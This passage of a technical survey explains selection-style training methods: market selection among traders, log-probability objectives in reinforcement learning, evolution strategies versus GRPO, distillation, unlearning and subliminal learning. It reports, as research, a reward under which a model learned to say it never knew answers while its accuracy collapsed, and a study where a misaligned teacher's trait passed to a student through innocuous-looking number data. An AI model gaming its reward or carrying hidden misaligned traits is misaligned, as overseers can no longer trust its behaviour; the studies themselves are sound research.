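Brennan and Lo's general formula gives the best mixture for the safe and risky variants above. If a fraction f of a line's members take the risky option, the line multiplies by 1.4 + 1.6f in good generations and by 1.4 − 0.9f in bad ones. Growth is fastest when f is about 0.34:

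| Line | Typical growth per generation | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 1.40 | 837-fold |
| All risky, shared luck | 1.22 | 58-fold |
| 34% risky, shared luck | 1.46 | 1,890-fold |
| All risky, separate luck | 1.75 | 72,600-fold |

The mixed line beats both pure lines only if offspring inherit the habit of mixing, as in Dekel and Scotchmer's example. If each inherits one fixed option instead, the safe variant wins.

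Expected-utility theory has difficulty explaining this behaviour, because a maximiser has no reason to choose at random unless the options are equally good, and here the risky option has the higher mean. Brennan and Lo conclude that a behaviour can be best for the population even if it looks irrational in the individual.

Some evidence suggests that people distinguish shared risks from separate ones. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, report laboratory experiments in which subjects treated the two differently, even though they shared outcomes only with the others in the room. This fits the evolutionary account, but people might also dislike shared losses for social reasons.

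### When markets favour accurate beliefs

Wealth multiplies too, so markets can select among investors much as natural selection acts on variants. In an example from *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), traders bet on which of two states will occur next. They all save the same fraction of their wealth and divide their bets in proportion to the probabilities they assign to the two states, which is the best plan for someone with logarithmic utility.

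Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of days. One trader believes this, and another puts the chance at 90 per cent. On a wet day, the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, and on a dry day by 0.4/0.1, or 4. The overconfident trader does better on most days, but over 20 days with 12 wet ones, the accurate trader's relative wealth grows about 505-fold. Their shares of total wealth change by Bayes' rule, just as the probabilities of two competing hypotheses would. The price of a bet on rain is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, so if they start equally rich, it moves from 75 per cent towards 60.

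In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove a more general result for complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on every possible event. If total resources stay within fixed limits, only beliefs and patience determine who survives. Traders sell claims on futures they think nearly impossible and buy claims on futures they expect, so those with accurate beliefs hold the claims that pay. More patience can make up for less accurate beliefs. Attitudes to risk don't affect survival, so this kind of market doesn't favour logarithmic utility over other utility functions.

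*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) restates their earlier finding that, when selection acts on fixed rules for saving and betting, the winner saves at the highest rate and bets according to the true probabilities. Expected-utility maximisers whose utility functions lead to other rules can lose to traders whose rules fit no rational preference. The complete-markets theorem instead assumes that every trader already maximises expected utility, so it shows selection among beliefs but gives no reason to expect selection to produce such maximisers.

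Traders with accurate beliefs can also lose out when markets are incomplete. Optimists may push asset prices so high that accurate traders sensibly spend more now and save less, until they have almost no wealth left. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), the curvature of traders' utility functions affects survival once total resources can grow without limit. This is because curvature governs how readily traders exchange spending now for spending later, not because of attitudes to risk, since the same would happen in an economy with no uncertainty. Blume and Easley also discuss work by Condie on traders who prefer known odds to unknown ones, contrary to expected-utility theory. Such traders can survive if the economy as a whole faces no risk. If it does face risk, and their range of beliefs comfortably includes the truth, traders with accurate beliefs drive them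 out.

### What training on right and wrong answers maximises

Training can imitate growth if it averages the logarithm of success instead of success itself. Some common methods for language models come close to this when answers are simply right or wrong. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several methods maximise the average over prompts of some rising function of p, the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly. The slope of that function is the weight a method gives to improving p:

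| Method | Function of p | Weight at p = 1% | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Training on correct answers only | ln p | 100 | 2 | 1 |

The GRPO row assumes very large groups of answers. The curve comes from dividing each answer's reward advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, √(p(1 − p)).

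The third method samples several answers to each prompt, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. The logarithm arises because every prompt with at least one correct answer gets the same total weight. If one prompt yields 50 correct answers out of 100 and another yields one, each of the 50 gets a weight of 1/50 and the single correct answer gets a weight of 1. If every correct answer had the same weight, the method would be the plain policy gradient.

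In a population of identical models, suppose every model faces the same randomly drawn prompt in each generation. Each answers once, leaving two copies if it succeeds and none if it fails. If p is the probability of success on that prompt, the population multiplies by 2p, so its long-run growth rate is the average of ln p over prompts, plus ln 2. The prompt is the shared condition in the formula above, and the randomness in each answer is independent across models.

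The choice of function matters when prompts compete for the same parameters. In the earlier example with one parameter and two situations, the network trained on average reward chose well 99.7 per cent of the time in the common situation and 5 per cent of the time in the rarer one. With the logarithm, the figures would be about 95 and 18 per cent. With GRPO's curve, they would be about 99.999 and 0.3 per cent, because GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the network nearly always gets right. The objective based on the logarithm has only one peak in this example, so the starting point would not affect the result.

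The resemblance to growth ends when success is very rare. In the imagined population, a variant that can never solve a prompt dies out the first time the prompt comes up. A training run that samples no correct answer skips the prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much this skipping reduces a prompt's weight. With eight answers per prompt, a prompt with a 1 per cent success rate gets a weight of about 7.7 instead of 100, and the weight approaches 100 only as the number of answers grows.

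The logarithm also doesn't make a model cautious about every risk. It applies to the chance of success, so it doesn't affect how the model treats a reward that might be 3 or 0.5. Even when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the effect depends on how they are grouped. If all the answers to a prompt are produced under the same hidden circumstance, such as a broken tool, the method takes the logarithm separately for each circumstance and penalises the shared risk. If the circumstance is drawn separately for each answer, the risk averages out before the logarithm applies.

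Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these curves to plain p. With a single prompt, or a model that can learn to solve every prompt, all the curves have the same best policy. Davis and Recht also doubt that the logarithm has a rigorous justification in reward training, since the usual statistical argument for it assumes one correct answer per prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* defends the logarithm as the principled choice for any task where the result is either right or wrong.

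Its experiments suggest that the choice matters in practice. The logarithmic method matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics tests with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Plain reward training and GRPO also pushed success rates on individual prompts towards 0 or 1, while the logarithmic method kept a broad spread. These results are consistent with the argument of Davis and Recht, who compare the best possible policies and accept that the curve may change the course of training. A model with limited capacity or training time may never reach the point where the curves agree.

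## Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and population-based training

Like selection with copying, an evolution strategy uses a varied population, but it doesn't copy the members that score well. It tries many random changes to a network's parameters, moves the parameters in the direction of the score-weighted average of those changes, and discards all the variants. Genetic algorithms and population-based training do copy high-scoring members, so comparing the three methods helps separate the effect of copying from the effect of having a population.

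### One round of an evolution strategy

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, describe a version for language models. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw N random perturbations. Each contains a separate random number for every parameter, from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one.
2. Multiply each perturbation by a small noise scale σ, add it to the current parameters, and score the resulting network on the training tasks.
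3. Standardise the N scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Multiply each perturbation by its standardised score and average the N products. Multiply this average by a step size α and add it to the original parameters.

As a formula, the last step is

new parameters = old parameters + α × average of (standardised score × perturbation)

The toy network with two parameters had a score of 10 and slopes of 3 and −1. Take a noise scale of 0.01 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, four perturbations of plus or minus one instead of normal random numbers:

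| Perturbation | Score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10.02 | 0.63 |
| (1, −1) | 10.04 | 1.26 |
| (−1, 1) | 9.96 | −1.26 |
| (−1, −1) | 9.98 | −0.63 |

The average of the products is (0.95, −0.32), which is the gradient (3, −1) scaled to length one. With a step size of 0.005, the score rises to about 10.016. The new network differs from all four variants. Copying the second variant would have raised the score more in this round, but that advantage disappears in networks with billions of parameters.

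Qiu and colleagues' software doesn't store each variant as a separate network. It adds the noise to the one network it holds, scores the result, then regenerates the same noise from a stored random seed and subtracts it. Because it doesn't use backpropagation, it needs little more memory than running the model does. The model also uses greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token, so all differences in score come from the parameters.

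### The slope of a smoothed score

The method can find a slope without calculating one because the perturbations sample the neighbourhood of the current parameters. Define the smoothed score at a point as the average score of networks randomly perturbed from that point. If the centre moves slightly to the right, networks on the right become more common in the sample and those on the left become rarer. For normally distributed noise, each network's frequency changes in proportion to its perturbation divided by σ. The slope is therefore

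slope of smoothed score = average of (score × perturbation) / σ

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for any number of parameters. Subtracting the mean score does not change the result on average, because the perturbations average zero. Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the length of the step. The formula uses only scores, so it works even if the score jumps from one value to another.

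Smoothing favours broad peaks over narrow ones. Suppose that, as one parameter varies, the score has a bell-shaped peak of height 1 and width 0.1, and another far away of height 0.6 and width 1. With a noise scale of 0.2, their smoothed heights are about 0.45 and 0.59, so the broad peak becomes the higher one. An evolution strategy therefore favours networks that still work after small random changes to their parameters. How much this matters for language models is uncertain, because they tolerate only very small noise scales. In *ESSAM*, Sun, Dang and colleagues (2026) argue that the plain method still tends towards sharp peaks, and they add a step that searches for flatter ones.

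### Progress when every variant is worse

Evolution strategies do not depend on finding variants that beat the parent model. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Early in training, many of the 30 variants in each round beat the parent. Later, almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. The same happened with an image network of only 60,000 parameters.

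A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Each perturbation contains billions of random numbers, so all the perturbations have almost the same length. If the score curves downwards equally in all directions, every variant therefore loses about the same amount from moving away from the parent. Suppose that loss is 5 standard deviations of the variants' scores. The best of 30 variants is typically about 2 standard deviations above their average, so it is still about 3 below the parent. Subtracting the mean score removes the shared loss and leaves the differences due to the slope.

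Suppose the step size is half the noise scale, as in most of the language-model work. The update gains 0.5 from moving uphill. Averaging cancels much of the random sideways movement, so the squared length of the update is 1/120 of a variant's. Its loss from curvature is therefore 5/120, or about 0.04, and the parent improves by about 0.46 even though all 30 variants were worse than the parent.

By Dailey and colleagues' formula, an update to 7 billion parameters based on 30 variants still moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill.

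They also tested whether averaging was necessary. In one run, they took only the best of the 30 perturbations and shrank it to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average. They also tried smaller perturbations, and some of these did beat the parent. But progress was slower because the differences between variants were harder to tell from noise.

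The weighted average has a counterpart in selection. Suppose a variant scoring one standard deviation above the mean left 1.5 copies, and one scoring a standard deviation below left half a copy. The population's average parameters would then shift by exactly the same amount as in the update with a step size of half the noise scale. This shift is the covariance term in the Price equation. A real population would keep its successful variants, but an evolution strategy replaces all the variants with a single network at the new average, then generates new variants around it. As with gradient steps, that network may behave in ways that nobody has tested.

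### Methods that copy winners

A genetic algorithm keeps the best-scoring networks and makes mutated copies of them, sometimes after mixing the parameters of two parents. The earliest evolution strategy, from the 1960s, also copied winners, since it compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one.

In the calculation above, a genetic algorithm that kept its best network would make no progress with full-size perturbations. With mutations a fifth as large, the loss from curvature falls from 5 to 0.2 and the best of 30 gains about 0.4 from the slope, so the winner ends up about 0.2 above its parent. This is less than half the gain from averaging with the same number of trials. A genetic algorithm discards most of the information in the other 29 scores, which averaging uses.

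Other strengths of genetic algorithms are that they can keep several very different networks at once and that the winning network has itself been scored. But the largest networks Qiu and colleagues list for them are small by current standards. A mutation-only version gave encouraging results in 2017 on networks with up to about 4 million parameters, and a 2024 attempt to fine-tune about 9.5 million parameters did worse than Adam.

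Population-based training, introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg et al., 2017), alternates between gradient steps and copying. Several networks train in parallel by gradient steps, each with its own hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the step size, that gradient training leaves unchanged. At intervals, the program replaces the weights and hyperparameters of a poorly performing network with those of a better one. It then changes the copied hyperparameters at random, and gradient training resumes. The copying contributes to the selection term of the Price equation, while the gradient steps and random changes contribute to the transmission term.

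This is free copying in the full sense, but it favours whatever scores well at the next comparison, which may not be what would do best in the end. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) calls the process greedy and gives the learning rate as an example. Good hand-made schedules keep the learning rate high for much of the run, but lowering it early can bring a quick gain. Suppose two networks both score 60. One keeps its high learning rate and would climb slowly to 90, while the other lowers its rate, jumps to 68 and can never pass 70. If the comparison comes just after the jump, the second network replaces the first, and the population loses its chance of reaching 90.

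### From small networks to language models

Tim Salimans and colleagues applied evolution strategies to deep neural networks in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The method performed about as well as gradient-based reward training on control tasks and games. Early studies typically used populations of 10,000 or more for networks of at most a few million parameters, so using the method on networks with billions of parameters seemed infeasible.

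Qiu and colleagues then trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters with a population of only 30. On Countdown, evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent under the better of two GRPO set-ups. They used the same hyperparameters for every evolution-strategy run but tuned GRPO's separately for each model.

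Later comparisons found a much smaller difference, usually in GRPO's favour. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on two small models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases, mostly by no more than about four points. On Countdown, however, one model reached 37.6 per cent with GRPO and 15.2 per cent with evolution strategies. They suggest that the disagreement with Qiu and colleagues may come from differences in the version of GRPO, the hyperparameters or the test procedures.

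Sun and colleagues object that Qiu and colleagues trained on only 200 examples. Using the standard training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Sun's group got an average accuracy of 76.0 per cent with plain evolution strategies and 78.3 per cent with GRPO. Their flatness-seeking version of evolution strategies also reached 78.3 per cent, using about a tenth as much GPU memory as GRPO.

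Just 30 trials can guide changes to billions of parameters, probably because only a few combinations of parameters matter much when fine-tuning a model that is already capable. Ba and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trials. After 300 updates, cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training reward by 0.035 for a model with half a billion parameters, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion.

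### Similar accuracy, very different parameters

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared what the two methods do to a model's parameters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions, one after another. With 100 rounds per task, evolution strategies roughly matched GRPO in accuracy, but used about 3.7 times as much computation:

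| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy after training on it | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Distance from the original parameters, after Countdown | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| Parameters that had hardly changed, after Countdown | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| General-knowledge test after all four tasks (77.5% before) | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Instruction-following test after all four tasks (79.7% before) | 81.9% | 78.4% |

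Over the four tasks, the distance under evolution strategies was between 87 and 107 times GRPO's. Hoy and colleagues explain it as a random walk. Suppose the scores contained no information at all. Each product of a standardised score and a random perturbation would then have a variance of one, and the average of N products would have a variance of 1/N. After multiplying by the step size, every parameter would move with a variance of α²/N per round. Adding this up over d parameters and T rounds gives

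squared distance = α² d T / N

The formula does not use any information about what the model was learning. With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, it gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of 86.6, very close to the measured 87.3. For the end of the second, third and fourth tasks, it gives 122.5, 150.0 and 173.2, and the measured distances were 122.8, 150.0 and 173.0.

Learning accounts for very little of this movement. The expected movement along the gradient is at most α per round, so it can't exceed 0.075 in 100 rounds, less than a thousandth of the total distance. The rest is mostly in directions that barely affect the training score. Biologists call a similar process neutral drift, in which mutations that do not affect fitness become common or disappear by chance.

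Hoy and colleagues standardise the scores, so the steps don't shrink as the slope flattens. This kind of evolution strategy therefore keeps moving even when there is nothing left to gain, whereas gradient descent stops.

When Hoy and colleagues averaged the two trained models' parameters in various proportions, accuracy changed smoothly and never collapsed, even though the two methods had moved the model in almost unrelated directions.

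### Whether drift causes forgetting

Parameter changes that do not affect one task may still damage performance on another. Abdi and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually to about 10 per cent below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when they trained with GRPO instead. They attribute the forgetting to the large, widespread parameter changes that evolution strategies made, but they studied it with only one model, one training task and one other test.

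Hoy and colleagues' results are more mixed, as the two general tests in the table show. They also found that training on one task shifted the model's answers on the others, on average, by 0.53 times the shift on the trained task for evolution strategies and 0.23 times for GRPO. But this average comes from three runs, and the standard deviation for evolution strategies was 0.41, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. In a single run with a second model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4 to 20.3 per cent during the later tasks under evolution strategies but rose slightly under GRPO.

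Ba and colleagues found that drift need not lead to forgetting. Their models moved 41 to 44 times as far as under GRPO, yet did about as well as before on most tasks outside the training data. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set, which is plausible because Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues both used 200 examples per task. Another possible cause is that models keep drifting after learning has stopped, since under the random-walk formula the distance grows with the number of rounds. That would fit the continued fall on HellaSwag and Hoy and colleagues' finding that 300 rounds per task damaged earlier skills much more than 100 did.

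Ba and colleagues also undid the smaller parameter changes and found that accuracy on the trained task barely fell until they had undone most of them. They conclude that a small set of larger changes produces the gains. The result is weaker evidence than it seems that those parameters are special. If every parameter followed a random walk with the same small push in a useful direction, the largest tenth of the changes would still account for about 44 per cent of the net useful movement, because the push makes large changes in that direction more likely.

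### More correct answers in repeated attempts

Evolution strategies seem to avoid much of the decline in repeated attempts that reward training can cause. Ba and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and tested it on six tasks:

| Average over six tasks | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
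| Evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |

Results for their other models were similar, except that the largest, with 7 billion parameters, became slightly worse on single attempts when trained with evolution strategies. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same advantage in repeated attempts with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The advantage usually appeared with more than two attempts and grew as the number of attempts increased.

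Ba and colleagues begin their explanation with the population. If two variants solve a problem with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, one attempt from each has a 0.91 chance of producing at least one success. Two attempts from a single model with a success rate of 0.5 have only a 0.75 chance. But training discards the variants, so the final model gains this advantage only under further conditions, which they state in their proof.

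When training uses greedy decoding, that may be a simpler part of the explanation. GRPO samples answers at random, so its score can improve until the correct answer has nearly all the probability. With greedy decoding, the score depends only on which answer is most likely, so a model that gives the correct answer 40 per cent and two others 30 per cent each already gets the full score. Training still has to make the lead large enough that the perturbations don't change which answer is most likely, but after that it doesn't need to make the other answers any less likely.

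For the same reason, this training may leave some probability on a strictly dominated option. Once perturbations no longer make that option the most likely one, its remaining probability doesn't lower the model's fitness during training. If people then use the model with random sampling, it will sometimes choose that option.

### Scoring a whole network

An evolution strategy gives one score to a whole network, so the score can depend on how answers in separate conversations fit together. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used this to train self-knowledge. They asked a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The reward combined the two results:

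| | Model says it knows | Model says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the model answers correctly with probability p and says it knows with probability q, the average reward is 1 + q(2p − 1). The slope with respect to q is 2p − 1, so the model should say it knows if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and that it doesn't know otherwise. The slope with respect to p is 2q, which is never negative, so giving wrong answers on purpose never helps. If the reward depended only on whether the model's claim about knowing matched whether its answer was correct, the slope with respect to p would be 2q − 1. This is negative when the model usually says it doesn't know, so the model could then gain by answering wrongly. When Park and colleagues first tried such a reward, the model always said it didn't know and its accuracy fell to nearly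 zero.

The measure of self-knowledge compares how often the model claimed to know answers that it got right with how often it claimed to know answers that it got wrong. It is zero if the two rates are equal and about 1 if, for example, the model claims to know 69 per cent of the answers it gets right and 31 per cent of those it gets wrong. Evolution strategies raised it from 0.20 to 0.93 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 0.29 to 1.02 for one with 3 billion.

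Park and colleagues say that backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients, cannot work across separate conversations. This is too strong. No gradient has to pass from one conversation to the other, because a policy gradient needs only the reward and the log-probability of each answer:

gradient = average of reward × (gradient of log-probability of first answer + gradient of log-probability of second answer)

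Gradient methods also did fairly well in Park and colleagues' own experiments, where GRPO raised the measure to 0.70 for the smaller model and 0.87 for the larger. Evolution strategies did even better and took about a quarter of GRPO's computing time, although they needed more computation than GRPO in Hoy and colleagues' comparison. In one test, after the smaller model had learned a set of invented facts, GRPO training reduced its accuracy on them to nearly zero, while evolution strategies left it at 51 per cent.

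Scoring whole networks may reduce noise in the training signal. If one reward depends on 100 sampled answers, a policy gradient weights each answer by a reward that also reflects the other 99, so noise grows with the number of answers. An evolution strategy with greedy decoding doesn't sample its answers, so it avoids this source of noise.

It can also make related answers change together. In the workshop example, an all-metric system earned 2, an all-inch system earned 1 and a mixture earned nothing. Suppose a model chooses drawings in one conversation and tools in another, and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing metric in both. If the model samples the two answers independently, the average reward is 2p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.1, the slope is −1.4, so a policy gradient with a joint reward moves the model towards inches, because most metric drawings are paired with inch tools.

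With greedy decoding, each variant chooses the same system both times. Variants that a perturbation has pushed past the halfway point score 2 and the others score 1, so the evolution strategy moves towards metric. If no variant gets that far, the scores are all equal and give no direction. This works without copying, but only because drawings and tools share a parameter. If separate parameters controlled them, the variants would mix the systems, and the strategy would move towards inches unless more than a third of the perturbed values of each parameter were on the metric side. The policy gradient would also move towards metric if a single random draw decided both answers.

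A joint score could also penalise cyclic preferences. A trainer could ask a model to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A in separate conversations, and deduct three cents if the answers formed a cycle. The expected loss from a cycle in one direction is three cents times the product of the probabilities of the three choices, so either method can reduce it by making any of those choices less likely. This only works if the trainer includes the test, just as a market only removes traders with cyclic preferences if someone runs the money pump on them.

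## Distillation: copying behaviour without copying weights

In distillation, gradient steps train a student network to produce the same outputs as a teacher network. Developers mostly use distillation to make smaller or cheaper models, so the student may differ from the teacher in size and design. Afterwards the two networks behave alike, though their weights may be unrelated. A gradient step on a single network cannot produce a second network with the same behaviour.

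### Three ways to imitate a teacher

Given the text so far, both models assign a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. Let t_i be the teacher's probability for token i and x_i the student's. The standard loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = sum of t_i × ln(t_i / x_i)

It is zero when the two models agree. If each token has its own logit, following the loss downhill changes the student's logits at the rates

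dy_i/dt = t_i − x_i

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the student gives them 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The loss is about 0.18, and the student's logits change at rates of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1.

This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which an outsider often can't see. A second method trains the student to predict text that the teacher has written, as in ordinary supervised training. It needs only that text, so it also works on a rival company's model. If the teacher happens to write the third token, the rates are −0.4, −0.4 and 0.8, which moves the student away from the teacher. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the rates are again 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, so sampling adds noise but no systematic error.

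A student that has seen only the teacher's text may do badly once it has to continue its own. If it had a 1 per cent chance at each token of writing something the teacher never would, 63 per cent of its 100-token answers would contain at least one such token, and its training would not have covered what to do next. On-policy distillation therefore has the student write and the teacher grade. In the words of *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student "determines where supervision is evaluated". The loss usually swaps the two models' roles:

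loss = sum of x_i × ln(x_i / t_i)

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes this as a reward of ln(t_i / x_i) for each token, which is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. The logits then follow the softmax policy gradient, which again changes slowly for options that the student rarely picks. If the teacher gives one of two options a probability of 90 per cent and the student gives it 0.1 per cent, that option's logit rises at a rate of about 0.9 under the first loss and 0.009 under the reversed one. The reversed loss is better at suppressing options that the student picks much more often than the teacher. If the student picks an option half the time and the teacher picks it once in a thousand, its logit falls at a rate of 1.7 under the reversed loss and 0.5 under the first.

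*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) finds that the teacher's grades become less useful as the student's text gets longer. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher is also given a correct solution to the problem.

### What a weight file keeps and a student may lack

Copying a network's weights preserves all of its behaviour, including its responses to prompts that nobody has tried. In distillation, the student model learns only from the prompts and teacher outputs in its training data.

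*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves an exact version of this for linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. Suppose the teacher's weights are 3 and −1, the student's weights start at zero, and the only training input is (1, 1), for which the teacher gives 2. Every gradient step changes both of the student's weights equally, so they end at 1 and 1, and the student also gives 2. But for the input (1, −1), the teacher gives 4 and the student gives 0. A second training input that wasn't a multiple of (1, 1) would have determined both weights. In general, a linear student recovers the teacher exactly if it sees at least as many data points as there are weights.

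If the student starts from other weights, the same reasoning gives

final weights = starting weights + the part of (teacher's weights − starting weights) that the training data reveal

For large networks this is at best an approximation near the starting point, but it suggests that the student will lack whatever the teacher's outputs don't show and keep whatever it already had that the training data don't affect.

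In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared copying behaviour into an already trained model with copying it into one that started from random weights. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. A third model started from random weights and went through the same matching. When they then trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the model that started from random weights took about as long to learn it as the English-only model. The same happened with models that were supposed to add and subtract but not to multiply or divide.

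Two models can give nearly the same outputs and still differ in what their weights contain. This matters for unlearning, which means training a model to lose an unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues tested three unlearning methods and found that each mostly suppressed the ability, which came back after a little further training. When they distilled the suppressed model into a student with random weights, the student relearned the ability far more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never had it. The benefit was smaller where the unlearning had worked badly.

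Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights with noise and repairing the damage by distillation. More damage slowed relearning but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It was less successful with Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model from Google, whose score on a general-knowledge test fell by 4.88 per cent. They suspect that they distilled it on too little text.

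In the language experiment, the data included Korean text, so the students had practised responding to it as a model without Korean would. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested whether a student also copies its teacher's behaviour on inputs missing from the student's training data. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and clothes, then trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the network as it was before the confusion and trained only to match the teacher's outputs on digits. With convolutional networks, a standard design for images, the student picked up almost none of the confusion. With a narrow network of a simpler design, the student mixed up trousers and sandals about 41 per cent as often as the teacher.

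### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues found the same kind of leak in language models and called it subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint and in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the main experiment. The researchers told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to have a trait such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on those numbers. The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.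 Transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number sequences. A filter removed the badly formatted ones, and five students trained on 10,000 of the rest. A control group trained on numbers that the same model wrote without the prompt about a favourite.

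The effect varied by trait and by model. A student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, trained by a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, named him in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. It also occurred, usually more weakly, when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

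The numbers contained no obvious code, and a simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from the control sequences. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within each response destroys the signal.

### The theorem on one small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the leak. It applies when the teacher and student start from identical weights, the teacher takes one small gradient step on some training score, and the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs. Up to errors that vanish as the steps shrink, the student's step cannot lower its own performance on that training score, whatever inputs it sees. If the teacher's step changed its outputs on those inputs, the student's score rises.

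The toy network with two parameters shows why. Its score had slopes of 3 and −1, and a gradient step moved its parameters by 0.03 and −0.01, which raised the score by 0.1. Suppose an unrelated output, such as a number the network writes, has slopes of 2 and 1. The teacher's step raises this output by 2 × 0.03 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.05. A student with the original weights can match that by moving along the output's slopes, which changes its parameters by 0.02 and 0.01. Its score rises by 3 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.05, half the teacher's gain, although its training did not use the score.

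The overlap between the gradients of the score and the output determines both how training on the score changes the output and how training on the output changes the score. The change in the student's score is therefore proportional to the square of the overlap, so it can't be negative. If the output's slopes were −1 and 2, the teacher's step would lower the output by 0.05, and a student that copied this fall would still gain 0.05 in score. If the slopes were 1 and 3, the overlap would be zero and copying the teacher would not change the student's score.

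The signs need not match if the student has different weights. Suppose the output has slopes of 2 and 1 in the teacher but −1 and 2 in the student. To raise the output by 0.05, the student has to change its weights by −0.01 and 0.02, which lowers its score by 0.05. Averaged over many unrelated outputs, such gains and losses would tend to cancel.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same squared form for a network with separate outputs for its task and for imitation. They note that the exact guarantee no longer holds over many steps, because the slopes change as the networks move. Zhang and Chen observed one consequence of this when they trained their teacher harder. Students at first learned more from it, then less once it had moved too far from the shared starting point.

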